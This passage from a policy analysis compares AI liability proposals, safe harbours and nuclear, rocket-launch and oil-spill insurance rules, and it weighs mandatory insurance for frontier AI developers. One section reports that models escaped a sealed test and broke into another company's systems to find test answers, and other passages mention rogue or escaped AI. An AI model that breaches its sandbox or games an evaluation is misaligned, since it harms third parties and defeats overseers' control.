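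Exclusive liability also weakens the incentives of everyone except the developer. If a power company removed a model's safeguards, gave it control of the grid and caused a huge blackout, the company would owe its customers nothing under Trout's rule. Trout cites research finding that developers are usually in the best position to prevent harm, and that operators can do less as models become more autonomous. This is a good answer for models that run on the developer's own servers, where the developer can monitor customers and cut them off, but a poor one for published weights, whose use the developer can't control.

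The Future of Life Institute's bill handles deployers better. It exempts them from strict liability but leaves them open to ordinary negligence claims, so the power company would still have a reason to be careful. The drawback is more litigation over blame, and more insurance policies that might have to pay for the same disaster. Trout could get a similar result by letting the developer's insurer recover money from a reckless deployer, although victims would still collect only up to the cap.

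### A shield for certified developers

Ball doubts that developers should pay for customers' misuse at all. Victims of telephone fraud can't sue the phone company, and Ball expects AI to become as basic to the economy as telephones or electricity. Ball also thinks lawsuits are a wasteful way to compensate people. Victims receive about half of the money paid out in US injury litigation, compared with an estimated 85% in the federal scheme for vaccine injuries. Lawyers also tend to go after the richest company involved. Ball's example is Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese start-up built using models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If Manus caused harm, Anthropic would be the easiest company to sue, however small its part.

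The phone comparison is limited because an AI developer can train its model to refuse dangerous requests and can watch for signs of misuse. Ball accepts that developers should do both, but wants to achieve this through private standards. A government commission would license several competing private bodies, which would write safety standards and audit developers once a year. Developers could choose whether to join. Those that passed the audit would be immune from lawsuits over misuse, unless they had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent (extremely careless).

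The shield would not cover fraud by a model that escaped during internal testing, or breaches of consumer protection or civil rights law. If the commission found that a private body had ignored violations, it could revoke the body's licence, and every developer the body had certified would lose its shield. This gives careful developers a reason to avoid a lax certifier. The threat is weaker if revocation applies only to future harm, because the victims of the disaster that exposed the certifier would still be unable to sue.

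For customers' misuse, this safe harbour is close to a risk budget of zero. A certified developer doesn't have to show that it could pay for such harm, and an insurer has almost no liability to price. The exceptions leave the developer with a little to lose. Suppose a developer with $20 billion expects to lose its shield in one misuse disaster out of ten, whatever it does. It then has an average of $2 billion to lose in each disaster, which was too little to justify any safety spending in the worked example above. Its safety spending would depend almost entirely on what the certifier required.

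In their comments for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil and Arnold object on similar grounds to safe harbours in general. They argue that a safe harbour would greatly reduce developers' incentive to do anything the standard doesn't require. They consider granting one in return for measures as light as transparency and outside verification historically unusual. Companies can already show in court that they followed best practice, which counts as evidence of reasonable care but doesn't make them immune from liability.

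Ball replies that without certification, judges and juries with no special knowledge of AI would write the first safety standards, one lawsuit at a time, and that a single bad ruling could set the American industry back by months. This is a fair criticism of relying on courts alone, but it doesn't justify full immunity for catastrophes. Nobody yet knows which precautions will prevent them, and a certifier can require only the precautions it knows about.

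Ball offers a version that would keep a risk budget for large disasters. The shield could cover only incidents below a threshold, such as $500 million in damage. Above that, the law could presume that the developer took reasonable care and let victims prove otherwise, or it could remove the protection altogether. With no protection above the threshold, lawmakers could still require insurance for the largest losses, and developers would avoid many smaller lawsuits.

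An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would limit lawsuits against AI developers over "critical harms", according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). These harms include 100 deaths or serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage, and the use of AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To qualify, a developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, and must have published safety and transparency reports. A careless but not reckless developer that met these conditions would be protected in the disasters that a risk budget is meant to cover. The thresholds are close to those in the Future of Life Institute's bill, which uses them to impose liability rather than remove it.

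California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, was closer to Ball's approach, with private certifiers and some protection in injury lawsuits. The frontier AI laws that California, New York and Illinois have enacted focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### The law in December 2026

In the United States, a developer's liability for AI harm still depends mainly on ordinary state law, especially negligence. The Trump administration wants to keep it that way. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks think existing liability law would work better than new rules. In October, a new federal task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy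 "any and all harm".

Existing law may not support that demand. Legal experts told Eastland that there are few precedents on who must pay for damage by a rogue AI agent, or on how careful its developer has to be. The cases now before the courts mostly concern individual deaths. Ramakrishnan describes one brought by the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after ChatGPT allegedly encouraged him. The family accuses OpenAI of rushing the model to market over its own safety researchers' objections, and OpenAI replies that it tested the model thoroughly. Such cases may clarify what counts as reasonable care, but insurers can learn little from them about a $20 billion disaster.

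Several members of Congress want to extend liability. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan has proposed the CLAIM Act, which would help outsiders harmed by an AI model sue its developer. Hashim, Irwin and Ford say the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Ball also thinks a developer should be liable if its model escapes and harms outsiders, so there is little disagreement on this point. The dispute over immunity is mainly about harm that customers cause on purpose.

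When someone misuses a model, a court also has to decide how much the model contributed to the harm. The definition of catastrophic risk in *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, excludes harm from information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form, and harm from a combination of programs if the AI model did not materially contribute. The bill uses this definition for safety oversight, but legislators could also use it in a liability law. The Future of Life Institute's bill has no such exclusions, so courts would have to settle these questions under the general law of causation.

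Anthropic's draft federal bill uses numbers similar to those in the liability proposals, but they determine when the government can stop a release, not who pays after a disaster. The government could block a model that imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, but only if the danger came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an AI beyond human control (Ghaffary, 2026, *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers*). *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Anthropic has said that it will revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

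Under California's SB 53, the state can fine a large frontier developer up to $1 million per violation, for example for breaking the developer's own published safety framework. The maximum fine equals only about half an hour's sales at the revenue reported for Anthropic in early 2026. The fine goes to the state, so it does not compensate victims.

Another option is to treat AI models as products. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a companion to its strict liability bill, would do this for frontier models. It would allow joint liability across the whole AI supply chain, whereas the strict liability bill exempts deployers. Ramakrishnan points out that product liability has a serious gap for frontier AI because it generally doesn't cover a model that the developer uses only internally, so it could miss one that escaped before release.

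The European Union has moved towards product liability as well. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, counts software as a product. The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to help victims prove that a careless company caused their harm, but withdrew it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps left by the withdrawal and the case for trying again. Recent incidents with AI agents have added to the pressure for a new proposal, because some of the harm occurred during testing, before the developer put any product on the market.

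## How nuclear, space and oil law set the required amount

Once a law makes a company liable for disasters, someone still has to choose how much the company must be able to pay. The United States has done this in three different ways for nuclear reactors, rocket launches and oil drilling. Reactor owners must buy as much insurance as is available on the market. Launch companies insure up to an amount the government calculates from a probability. For offshore oil, Congress set a cap by statute, and the damage from the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill far exceeded it.

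### Reactors: as much cover as insurers will sell

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to encourage private investment in nuclear power. Reactor owners have to show that they can pay for an accident, and in return the Act limits what they can owe.

The amount required for a large reactor doesn't depend on an estimate of the harm it could do. The U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* sets the first layer of insurance at the most that private insurers offer at reasonable cost and on reasonable terms. This is now $500 million per site, according to the *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors. A single pool of insurers, American Nuclear Insurers, provides all of this coverage, and a site with one reactor pays an average of about $1.1 million a year for it. The pool describes the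 $500 million as a lifetime limit, so claims from one accident reduce what is left for the next.

In the second layer, all reactor owners promise to pay after an accident at any one of their plants. The Congressional Research Service (2025) calls this a form of industry self-insurance. Each owner would owe a "retrospective premium" of up to $158 million per reactor, for a total of about $15 billion across the 95 reactors in the scheme. Owners pay at most $24.7 million per reactor a year, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years. If victims need the money sooner, the NRC can ask Congress for an advance or borrow from the Treasury, and the owners repay it with interest.

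Owners must prove every year that they could keep this promise. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Provisions Applicable Only to Applicants and Licensees Other Than Federal Agencies* lets them use a surety bond, a letter of credit, government securities held in escrow, or accounts showing they could find the cash within three months. If an owner doesn't pay, the NRC can pay instead, take a claim on the owner's property and suspend its licence. A separate rule requires $1.06 billion of property insurance at each site. The NRC added it after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, because it feared an owner might be unable to afford to clean up its own reactor.

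The Act caps total liability for one accident at the sum of these layers plus a 5% surcharge on the retrospective premiums, or about $16.3 billion. The cap protects everyone who might be liable, including the companies that designed and supplied the reactor. Victims can sue those companies, but the money comes from the operator's cover. Trout's proposal for AI goes further, since it would let victims sue only the developer.

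Suppose an accident at a plant with one reactor does $10 billion of harm to the public. The table compares it with a $100 billion accident.

| Layer | $10 billion accident | $100 billion accident |
|---|---|---|
| The site's own insurance | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Retrospective premiums from 95 reactors | $9.5 billion ($100 million each) | $15 billion ($158 million each) |
| Surcharge | None | $0.75 billion ($7.9 million each) |
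| Left for Congress to deal with | Nothing | About $83.7 billion |

If damages exceed the cap, the statute commits Congress to review the accident and take "whatever action is determined to be necessary" to compensate the public in full. Congress could tax reactor owners to raise the money, but it has not set any aside, and a future Congress would decide what was necessary.

In the $10 billion accident, the owner of the damaged plant pays a retrospective premium of $100 million, the same as the owner of a well-run reactor elsewhere. The damaged plant's owner also loses a valuable reactor, which is probably the bigger financial reason to be careful. The shared premium mainly gives owners a reason to worry about how others run their plants.

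No accident has yet drawn on the second layer. At Three Mile Island, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, about half of the $140 million available in the first layer, and the last lawsuit ended in 2003. That is the only serious accident that has tested how well the nuclear regime compensates victims, though Trout calls the regime a successful precedent for AI.

For some smaller reactors, the NRC does calculate a sum. It multiplies $185 by the reactor's maximum heat output in kilowatts, then by a population factor between 1 and 2. The factor is based on the communities within a circle around the reactor. The NRC divides each community's population by the square of its distance in miles and adds the results. The formula is crude, but anyone can check it with a map and census data. For a 50-megawatt reactor, the amount before applying the population factor is $9.25 million.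 If the only community nearby has 40,000 people and is four miles away, the sum is 2,500, the factor is 1.2 and the owner needs $11.1 million of cover. If that community is one mile away, the factor is 2 and the owner needs $18.5 million.

### Whether the nuclear cap is a subsidy

Critics call the Price-Anderson Act a government subsidy to the nuclear industry, according to the reference publisher EBSCO. The Act's liability cap leaves victims or taxpayers to bear losses above $16.3 billion. Without it, an owner would be legally responsible for those losses and might have to insure against them.

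The simplest measure of the subsidy is the expected loss above the cap. If each reactor had a one-in-100,000 chance per year of a $100 billion accident, with $83.7 billion of the loss above the cap, the subsidy would be about $837,000 per reactor per year. At a one-in-a-million chance, it would be about $84,000.

Published estimates differ just as widely. In 1990, the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put the subsidy at about $22 million per reactor per year under the rules then in force. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes reworked the calculation in 1998 and got about $2.3 million. The Congressional Budget Office's 2008 estimate was about $600,000. Ignoring inflation, these estimates imply a total subsidy of $57 million to $2.1 billion a year for today's 95 reactors.

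Part of this subsidy would exist without the Act, because bankruptcy already limits what an owner can pay. If an owner has $5 billion of assets, victims are much better off with a $16.3 billion pool than with an unlimited claim against that owner. The cap more clearly subsidizes an owner rich enough to pay more than its share of the pool. If the lowest estimate is right, the subsidy is smaller than the premium owners pay for the first $500 million of cover, and it probably has little effect on whether anyone builds a reactor. All the estimates depend on the chance of an accident that the United States has never had.

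### Rockets: a probability turned into a sum

Under treaties of 1967 and 1972, the United States is liable to other countries for damage caused by objects launched from its territory, even by private companies. This liability was part of the reason for a 1988 law on launch insurance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* (2025). To get a licence, a company has to insure against the "maximum probable loss" from its launch or show that it could pay that amount another way.

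The Code of Federal Regulations' *Financial Responsibility for Licensed and Permitted Activities* defines the maximum probable loss as the largest loss that one can reasonably expect from the launch. For most harm to outsiders, "reasonably expect" means a probability of at least one in ten million. In symbols:

$$\text{MPL} = \max\{L : P(\text{loss} \geq L) \geq 10^{-7}\}$$

For damage to government property, the cut-off is one in 100,000, because the government accepts more risk for itself than for the public.

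The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses launches, does the calculation by simulating thousands of possible accidents, covering each moment the rocket could fail and each way it could then behave (FAA, 2021). Each accident has a probability. The FAA calculates where each piece of debris would land and counts the people it would kill or seriously injure. It then adds up the probabilities to find the chance of at least one casualty, at least two, and so on. A similar calculation covers damaged buildings, but casualties usually determine the required amount.

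With invented numbers, the results for one launch might look like this:

| Casualties | Probability of at least this many | Cost at $3 million each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 in 1 million | $3 million |
| 10 | 1 in 1 million | $30 million |
| 30 | 1 in 10 million | $90 million |
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | $300 million |

The FAA finds the row where the probability falls to one in ten million, so this company has to insure for $90 million. The probability thus determines the size of the risk budget, which is set in dollars. That budget is far larger than the expected loss. If the launch would cause 0.00003 casualties on average, the expected cost of casualties is only $90.

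The method ignores the size of any loss less likely than the cut-off. If a second rocket had the same maximum probable loss but also a one-in-20-million chance of hitting a packed stadium, its operator would need no extra insurance.

In 1996, the FAA's launch office reasoned that the chance of a launch from a federal site hurting any outsider should be no more than about one in a million. A cut-off of one in a million would therefore have made the maximum probable loss zero, and companies would have needed no third-party insurance. The office didn't think Congress had intended this, so it set the cut-off at one in ten million. The Aerospace Rulemaking Committee, an industry advisory group, quotes this reasoning in *Part 440 Financial Responsibility* (2024) and objects that the cut-off does not rest on actuarial science. It wants the cut-off relaxed to one in a million, which would reduce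 the required cover in the example to $30 million.

The committee has a point about how the office chose the number, but its own case is weak. It relies on the fact that about 1,000 US launches since 1986 have not injured any outsiders. If the chance of injury were one in 10,000 per launch, 1,000 launches would still pass without an injury about 90% of the time. Statistically, the record rules out only a risk above roughly three in 1,000 per launch, which is 30,000 times the cut-off. Both sides depend on the simulation to estimate any smaller risk. The committee also says that the FAA refused it full access to the technical reports behind the model.

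The required amount depends just as much on the dollar value assigned to each casualty. The FAA chose $3 million in the 1980s, when juries often awarded around $1 million for a death in a transport accident. *Commercial Space Launch Insurance* (2017), a report by Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the figure was out of date and probably too low, which shifts risk to the government. A study for the FAA suggested roughly doubling it, which would raise the required cover in the example to $180 million. The committee wants to keep $3 million to hold down the cost of insurance.

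In a follow-up, GAO's *Commercial Space Launch Insurance* (2018) criticised the FAA for adopting a better simulation without rethinking the cut-offs, which set how unlikely a loss must be before the company can ignore it. The cut-offs in the regulations were still the same in August 2026. The FAA can use the simulation to estimate the probability of 30 casualties, but officials have to choose the cut-offs themselves.

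The U.S. Code's *Title 51—National and Commercial Space Programs* also caps the insurance companies must carry at $500 million for harm to outsiders and $100 million for damage to government property, or less if the world market doesn't offer that much at a reasonable cost. The requirement is often around $100 million, and the committee considers a requirement of $300 million to $400 million unreasonable and probably unachievable across the industry.

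If claims exceed the required insurance, the government may pay up to about $3.1 billion more (GAO's estimate for 2017), but Congress must first approve the money. The launch company is liable for anything beyond that, so its liability has no overall cap. The government coverage was due to expire in September 2025, but SpaceNews reported that the annual defence bill would extend it to September 2028. As of GAO's 2012 review, no claim had exceeded a company's insurance.

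The rules for launch insurance require the insurer to pay even if the launch company goes bankrupt, stops paying premiums or breaks the terms of the contract. This protects victims, but it removes one of the insurer's usual ways to limit moral hazard, the threat to refuse a claim. The FAA can accept this because it reviews each launch for safety itself.

### Oil: a cap that did not hold

The Oil Pollution Act of 1990, passed after the *Exxon Valdez* tanker spill in Alaska, requires ships and offshore wells to have proof of financial responsibility. Ships above 300 gross tons generally need a certificate of financial responsibility from the Coast Guard, showing that the owner or operator could pay up to a limit based mainly on the ship's size and type. The operator of an offshore well must show that it could pay between $35 million and $150 million, depending on the largest spill the well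 could cause. The top amount applies if that spill could exceed 105,000 barrels.

On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the *Deepwater Horizon* drilling rig killed 11 workers and started a spill from BP's Macondo well that lasted 87 days. A court later found that 3.19 million barrels had reached the Gulf of Mexico, about 30 times the worst-case spill volume above which operators must show the highest level of financial coverage under the US Oil Pollution Act. The Act capped the operator's liability for damages at $75 million. By 2018, BP estimated its total costs at about $65 billion.

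These two numbers aren't fully comparable, because the cap applied to economic losses and damage to natural resources but not to the cost of removing the oil or to fines. A fairer comparison is with the $8.1 billion BP agreed to pay for damage to natural resources alone, which was still more than 100 times the cap.

BP could not count on the cap even for these losses. The Act removes the cap if the company or its contractors were grossly negligent or broke a federal safety rule. Under heavy political pressure, BP promised in June 2010 to put $20 billion into a fund for claims, and it later formally waived the cap. In 2014, a federal judge found that BP had been grossly negligent, so it would probably have lost the cap anyway.

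Victims were lucky that the well belonged to one of the richest companies in the world, which could sell tens of billions of dollars of assets to pay them. A small driller could have met the same legal requirement by proving it could pay $150 million, and then gone bankrupt. A federal fund would have paid some of the remaining claims, up to $1 billion per spill at the time. In 2010, some members of Congress tried to raise the liability cap to $10 billion, and opponents replied that smaller companies would be unable to get insurance. The bills failed. Regulators have since raised the cap for inflation, to about $168 million in 2023.

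A liability cap that AI developers lose if they are careless would give them a reason to take at least the care that a court would demand, much as negligence law does. The nuclear cap has no exception for gross negligence, so it protects careful and careless operators equally. But removing a careless developer's cap adds to victims' compensation only if the developer has money beyond its insurance.

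### Testing the precedents against an AI model

Regulators could set amounts for these industries partly because the danger has a known location. The United States has fewer than a hundred large reactors, all at known sites, and the FAA knows where a rocket will take off and who lives under its path. A general-purpose AI model may run in dozens of data centres and serve hundreds of millions of people, and if the developer publishes its weights, nobody can count the copies. An accident at one reactor doesn't usually make others fail, but copies of a model share the same flaws, so a method for turning off its safeguards could work on all of them the same day.

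Weil's suggestion that the risk budget should belong to the company would settle who has to hold the money, but not how much. Regulators could adapt the formula for small reactors, replacing heat output with computing power and the nearby population with the number of users. This would be easy to check, but it would measure size much better than danger. A reactor's power is a fairly good guide to how much radioactive material it contains, whereas two models trained with the same computing power can differ greatly in how much information about making weapons they contain and how readily they provide it.

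The FAA's method transfers to AI even less well. Its simulation works because falling debris obeys known physics and a rocket can fail in a limited number of ways. Harm from an AI model usually depends on what people do with it and how well others defend themselves. Experts can still model particular scenarios, such as an attack on one type of power grid. Trout expects insurers, lacking past losses to study, to model the causes of AI disasters, as nuclear insurers have done. But the FAA needs a fairly complete list of possible accidents to find the one-in-ten-million loss, and nobody has such a list for a general-purpose model.

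Even with a complete list, the FAA's cut-off would not produce a usable sum. In the worked example above, a developer that spent $150 million a year on safety still had a 0.05% yearly chance of causing a $100 billion disaster. This is 5,000 times the FAA's cut-off for a launch, so the developer's maximum probable loss would be at least $100 billion. The figure would also be at least $100 billion for a developer that spent nothing on safety, so both would have to buy insurance up to the legal ceiling.

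A looser cut-off of one in 1,000 per year would count the disaster for the careless developer, whose risk was 1%, but not for the careful one. This would give developers a strong reason to reduce their risk below the cut-off. But a $100 billion requirement would then depend on whether an expert put the risk at 0.09% or 0.11%, and no one can currently estimate AI risk that precisely. A premium that rises gradually with the estimated risk is less sensitive to such errors.

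The FAA also deals with a shorter period of risk than an AI regulator would. Insurance for an orbital launch can end 30 days after the payload separates or the engines ignite, whichever comes later, because most of the danger to people on the ground has passed by then. A model's published weights can cause harm for years, even after the developer has released better models and perhaps gone out of business. A yearly policy would cover that harm only if the developer kept renewing it, or if the law required the developer to buy cover for later years in advance.

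The easiest condition to reproduce for AI is a regulator with access to a company's internal data, which a legislature can supply, unlike the physics of falling debris. The FAA doesn't calculate the required insurance for a launch company that withholds the data it requests, and without that calculation the company gets no licence. Licensing also includes a safety review that can stop a launch regardless of what the company can afford, so safety doesn't depend on the insurance amount alone. No US statute yet requires a licence to deploy a frontier model, but Congress could create that requirement and give the regulator, the insurer or both a right to see test results.

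The rule for large reactors requires the least knowledge about the danger, so it is the easiest to copy. Lawmakers could require developers to buy as much cover as insurers offer at a reasonable price and raise the amount as the market grows. The first nuclear layer, which was private insurance, began at $60 million in 1957, with $500 million of government indemnity above it, and had reached $140 million by 1979. This approach is weak because the amount depends on how much insurers are willing to risk, not on how much harm the technology could do. If the $300 million of cover that CSIS reports for OpenAI is the most it can buy, a law copied from the first nuclear layer would require $300 million.

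## Mandatory insurance and who would supply it

Insurers now offer a few hundred million dollars of cover. Lawmakers who want a larger risk budget have to require more than that, and then find someone to supply it.

### How a mandate should work

Lawmakers first decide which developers need insurance, which harms it must cover and the minimum policy limit. A developer then applies to an insurer, which inspects its models, security and deployment plans. The insurer can employ its own specialists or pay an outside firm to run tests. If the insurer is satisfied, it quotes a premium and sets conditions, such as keeping certain safeguards switched on. The developer must file proof of cover with the regulator before deploying. During the year, the insurer keeps monitoring the developer and can threaten to end the cover if the developer doesn't fix a problem.

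Some AI companies already buy insurance because their customers want protection. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, describes how Microsoft promised in late 2023 to cover customers' copyright losses from its AI tools. Within months, companies from OpenAI to Adobe had made similar promises, and smaller vendors bought insurance so that they could do the same. Dattani and Kvist co-founded AIUC, which sells such insurance.

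But customers bargain only for their own protection. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed test and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, where they expected to find the test answers. According to CSIS, Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI and little leverage. It asked for a full log of what the models had done and $100 million worth of computing for community defences, and OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS published its paper. A mandate mainly helps outsiders like Hugging Face, which never had a chance to negotiate.

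OpenAI was still testing the models when they broke out, so an insurance requirement that began at release would have come too late. Weil's mandate would start earlier, because it would require a new assessment for a new frontier training run.

### Trout's two designs

The $100 million and $2 billion mandates that Trout contrasts also differ in who must carry insurance, which harms it covers and who can supply it.

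| | Broad and shallow | Narrow and deep |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers, and businesses that use their models | A few developers at the frontier |
| Harms covered | Many kinds, mostly small and frequent | Named catastrophes |
| Policy limit | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers can exclude catastrophes | Insurers must cover weapons of mass destruction, failures of critical infrastructure and systemic failures of AI agents |
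| Who can be the insurer | Almost anyone, including a pure captive | Only highly rated insurers, and no pure captives |

The policy limit affects how much an insurer will spend on inspection. In the example above, a developer that spent $150 million a year on safety cut its yearly risk of a $100 billion disaster from 1% to 0.05%. An insurer with a $100 million policy would save $950,000 a year in expected claims if the developer took those precautions. With a $2 billion policy, it would save $19 million, which could pay for a good team of engineers. Trout expects insurers with small policies to wait for claims and then adjust their prices. An industry insider told Trout that insurers might at best form a working group on catastrophic AI risk, and at worst give the job to someone who is already too busy.

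Without the ban on exclusions, insurers would almost certainly exclude catastrophes, leaving the developer with a valid certificate but no cover for the harms that worried lawmakers. Naming the catastrophes also keeps them from being overlooked in a policy that mostly pays for chatbot errors.

Limiting the mandate to a few developers lets an insurer study each one closely and spares thousands of small businesses the paperwork. However, it leaves out developers just behind the frontier, which have the fewest assets and so the least to lose in a disaster. Trout suggests that if the law covered smaller developers, the required amount of insurance could rise with their activity. That would require a way to measure activity, and even a small developer can publish the weights of a dangerous model.

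Trout would bar pure captives because they bring in no outside judgment. If a founder underestimates a model's danger, the founder's captive probably will too. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for some of their risks since the 2010s, so if a mandate allowed captives, they could meet it without consulting anyone outside the company. Trout adds that this would hurt smaller rivals, which would have to look for cover in a market that the biggest customers had left.

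If a captive holds $2 billion that its parent can't take back, victims can still collect that money, just as they could under a minimum-assets rule. A ban on captives would also have to address what insurers call fronting, where a developer pays an outside insurer to issue the policy and then has its own captive reinsure the whole risk. The outside insurer would have little reason to inspect the developer, so the law should require it, or independent reinsurers, to keep a large share of the risk.

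The rating requirement is meant to stop weak insurers from winning customers with premiums too low to cover a disaster. Trout's example is a grade of A or above from AM Best, an agency that rates insurers' finances. Trout doesn't expect weak insurers to rush into an unfamiliar market, but a rating also makes it harder for developers to pressure an insurer into cutting its premiums. A pure captive has less reason to care about a downgrade because it has no other customers to lose.

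### The price of cover and the point where it runs out

After talking to insurers, Trout expects that a few large firms specialising in unusual risks might sell a frontier developer a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover. They would charge around 6–10% of the policy limit each year. By comparison, cyber insurance typically costs 0.05–0.5% of the limit, and insurance against errors in technology products costs 0.3–3%.

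If the annual premium is 6–10% of coverage, a $300 million policy would cost $18–30 million a year and a $2 billion policy would cost $120–200 million. The price for the $2 billion policy is hypothetical, because Trout expects the market to fail if the law requires much more than $500 million in coverage.

These are very cautious prices. Insurers usually aim to pay out 40–60% of their premiums in claims, so an annual premium of 6–10% of the policy limit implies that the insurer expects to pay out the full policy once every 17 to 42 years. In the worked example, even a developer that spent nothing on safety caused a disaster only once a century on average. Part of the difference would cover the insurer's uncertainty about the risk, and part would cover the expense of holding enough capital to pay one enormous claim.

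Large developers could afford mandatory insurance. A premium of $200 million is less than four days of the revenue reported for Anthropic in early 2026. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus shows it has raised $141 billion and has $131 billion on hand. These figures are hard to reconcile with PitchBook's earlier calculation that Anthropic had already used $126.8 billion of capital, but the prospectus is the better source. Anthropic could apparently pay a $20 billion judgment with money it already has, though it has also committed to spend about $800 billion on computing.

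For a developer this rich, a $2 billion policy adds little to what victims could collect. Trout accepts this and expects the main benefits to come from the insurer's influence on safety. *investigating an insurance for ai startup*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that frontier developers are poor customers for insurance because most are big enough to do without it and know much more about their models than an insurer does. Their size helps explain why a mandate would be needed. The knowledge gap is a bigger problem for the mandate, because an insurer can do little to make a model safer if it can't judge the model.

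Trout's upper limit of about $20 billion for one company comes from other industries. The largest single policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, have limits in the low billions, and a few companies hold several large policies. US property and liability insurers together have about $1.1 trillion of spare capital, which must also cover hurricanes, fires and everything else they insure.

AI developers can get only a small fraction of $20 billion in insurance coverage, partly because insurers fear a flaw that affects thousands of policies at once. Suppose an insurer sells a developer a $50 million policy and also insures 2,000 businesses that use its model for $1 million each. If 5% of those businesses make full claims because of a flaw in the model, the insurer owes them $100 million, on top of anything it owes under the developer's policy. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has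 said insurers can't afford a single mistake that turns into 1,000 or 10,000 losses.

### What insurers sell and exclude in 2026

According to CSIS, The Information reported in April 2026 that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from business policies. More than 60 insurers have filed such requests, mostly using standard forms from the Insurance Services Office, which writes policy language for much of the US industry. Its exclusion for generative AI in general liability policies took effect in January 2026. In July, its parent company confirmed it was working on exclusions for AI agents.

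Some insurers have written broader exclusions of their own. W.R. Berkley's would exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business might lose cover for a claim just because the person suing it alleged that it had used a chatbot.

The approval figures probably overstate how far insurers have withdrawn. Insurers do not have to use an exclusion once it is approved, and AIG says it has no plans to use the one it obtained. The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that fears that AI will be uninsurable will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They note that insurers are already paying some AI claims under existing policies, and they expect a separate market for AI risk to develop, as one did for cyber risk.

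CSIS also reproduces a table showing how eight kinds of business insurance cover 14 kinds of AI risk. Insurers exclude 90 of the 112 combinations and offer limited cover for another nine. The gaps in cover are smaller than these counts suggest, because a business needs only one of its policies to cover a given risk. If its general liability insurance pays for an injury, for example, it doesn't need its cyber insurance to pay too.

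Much of the remaining cover is "silent", which means the policy doesn't mention AI and nobody has priced the risk. Businesses can't rely on it. In February 2026, a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of claims about social media addiction, because their policies did not cover the kind of harm alleged.

Specialist insurers now sell policies that cover AI explicitly. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) presents the new exclusions as an opportunity for these insurers. AIUC offers up to $50 million per customer and Armilla up to $25 million. Munich Re pays if a model's accuracy falls below an agreed level. AXA XL sells an addition to its cyber policy for companies that develop or run their own generative models, but not for those that use someone else's service. The largest of these limits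 is a fortieth of the $2 billion in Trout's narrow mandate.

Even the new policies may not cover a flaw in a frontier model. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses that originate with the supplier of the underlying model, because one defect could affect many customers at once. The supplier may not cover the loss either. OpenAI's standard terms cap what it owes a business customer at the fees paid over the previous 12 months, except for intellectual property claims. A business that pays $100,000 a year and loses $5 million because of a faulty model could therefore recover at most $100,000 from OpenAI and perhaps nothing from its insurer.

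Requiring developers to carry insurance wouldn't close this gap, because the contract limits what the developer legally owes. The requirement would do more for people who never signed the contract.

The developers also have too little insurance. OpenAI's $300 million of cover, arranged through Aon, is small compared with the lawsuits it faces. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports from the company's prospectus that insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Anthropic also discloses in the prospectus that it has promised to compensate some other parties without a cap, and warns that a catastrophe could cause losses beyond insurers' "capacity or expertise" (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). Both companies have reportedly looked into setting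 up captives.

### Making AI easier to insure

CSIS does not recommend a mandate. Its four recommendations are meant to help insurers return to the market on their own. Fathom, a non-profit that developed one of the ideas, sponsored the research.

CSIS proposes starting with a national database of AI incidents. Companies would report routine failures to the US standards agency, NIST, voluntarily and anonymously, and get some legal protection in return. Pilots already report near misses this way. Congress would make reporting compulsory for severe incidents in health care and critical infrastructure. Schwarcz and Wolff, who doubt that insurers will regulate AI well, also want reporting of incidents to be compulsory. The database should help insurers price frequent failures, but it can't provide data on catastrophes that have never happened.

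CSIS also wants state insurance regulators to agree on how broad AI exclusions can be, and to map which losses businesses can't insure. Insurers would have to state by a deadline whether each type of policy covers AI. Lloyd's of London introduced a similar rule for cyber risk in 2019. The rule led to some new exclusions, but customers at least knew what their policies didn't cover.

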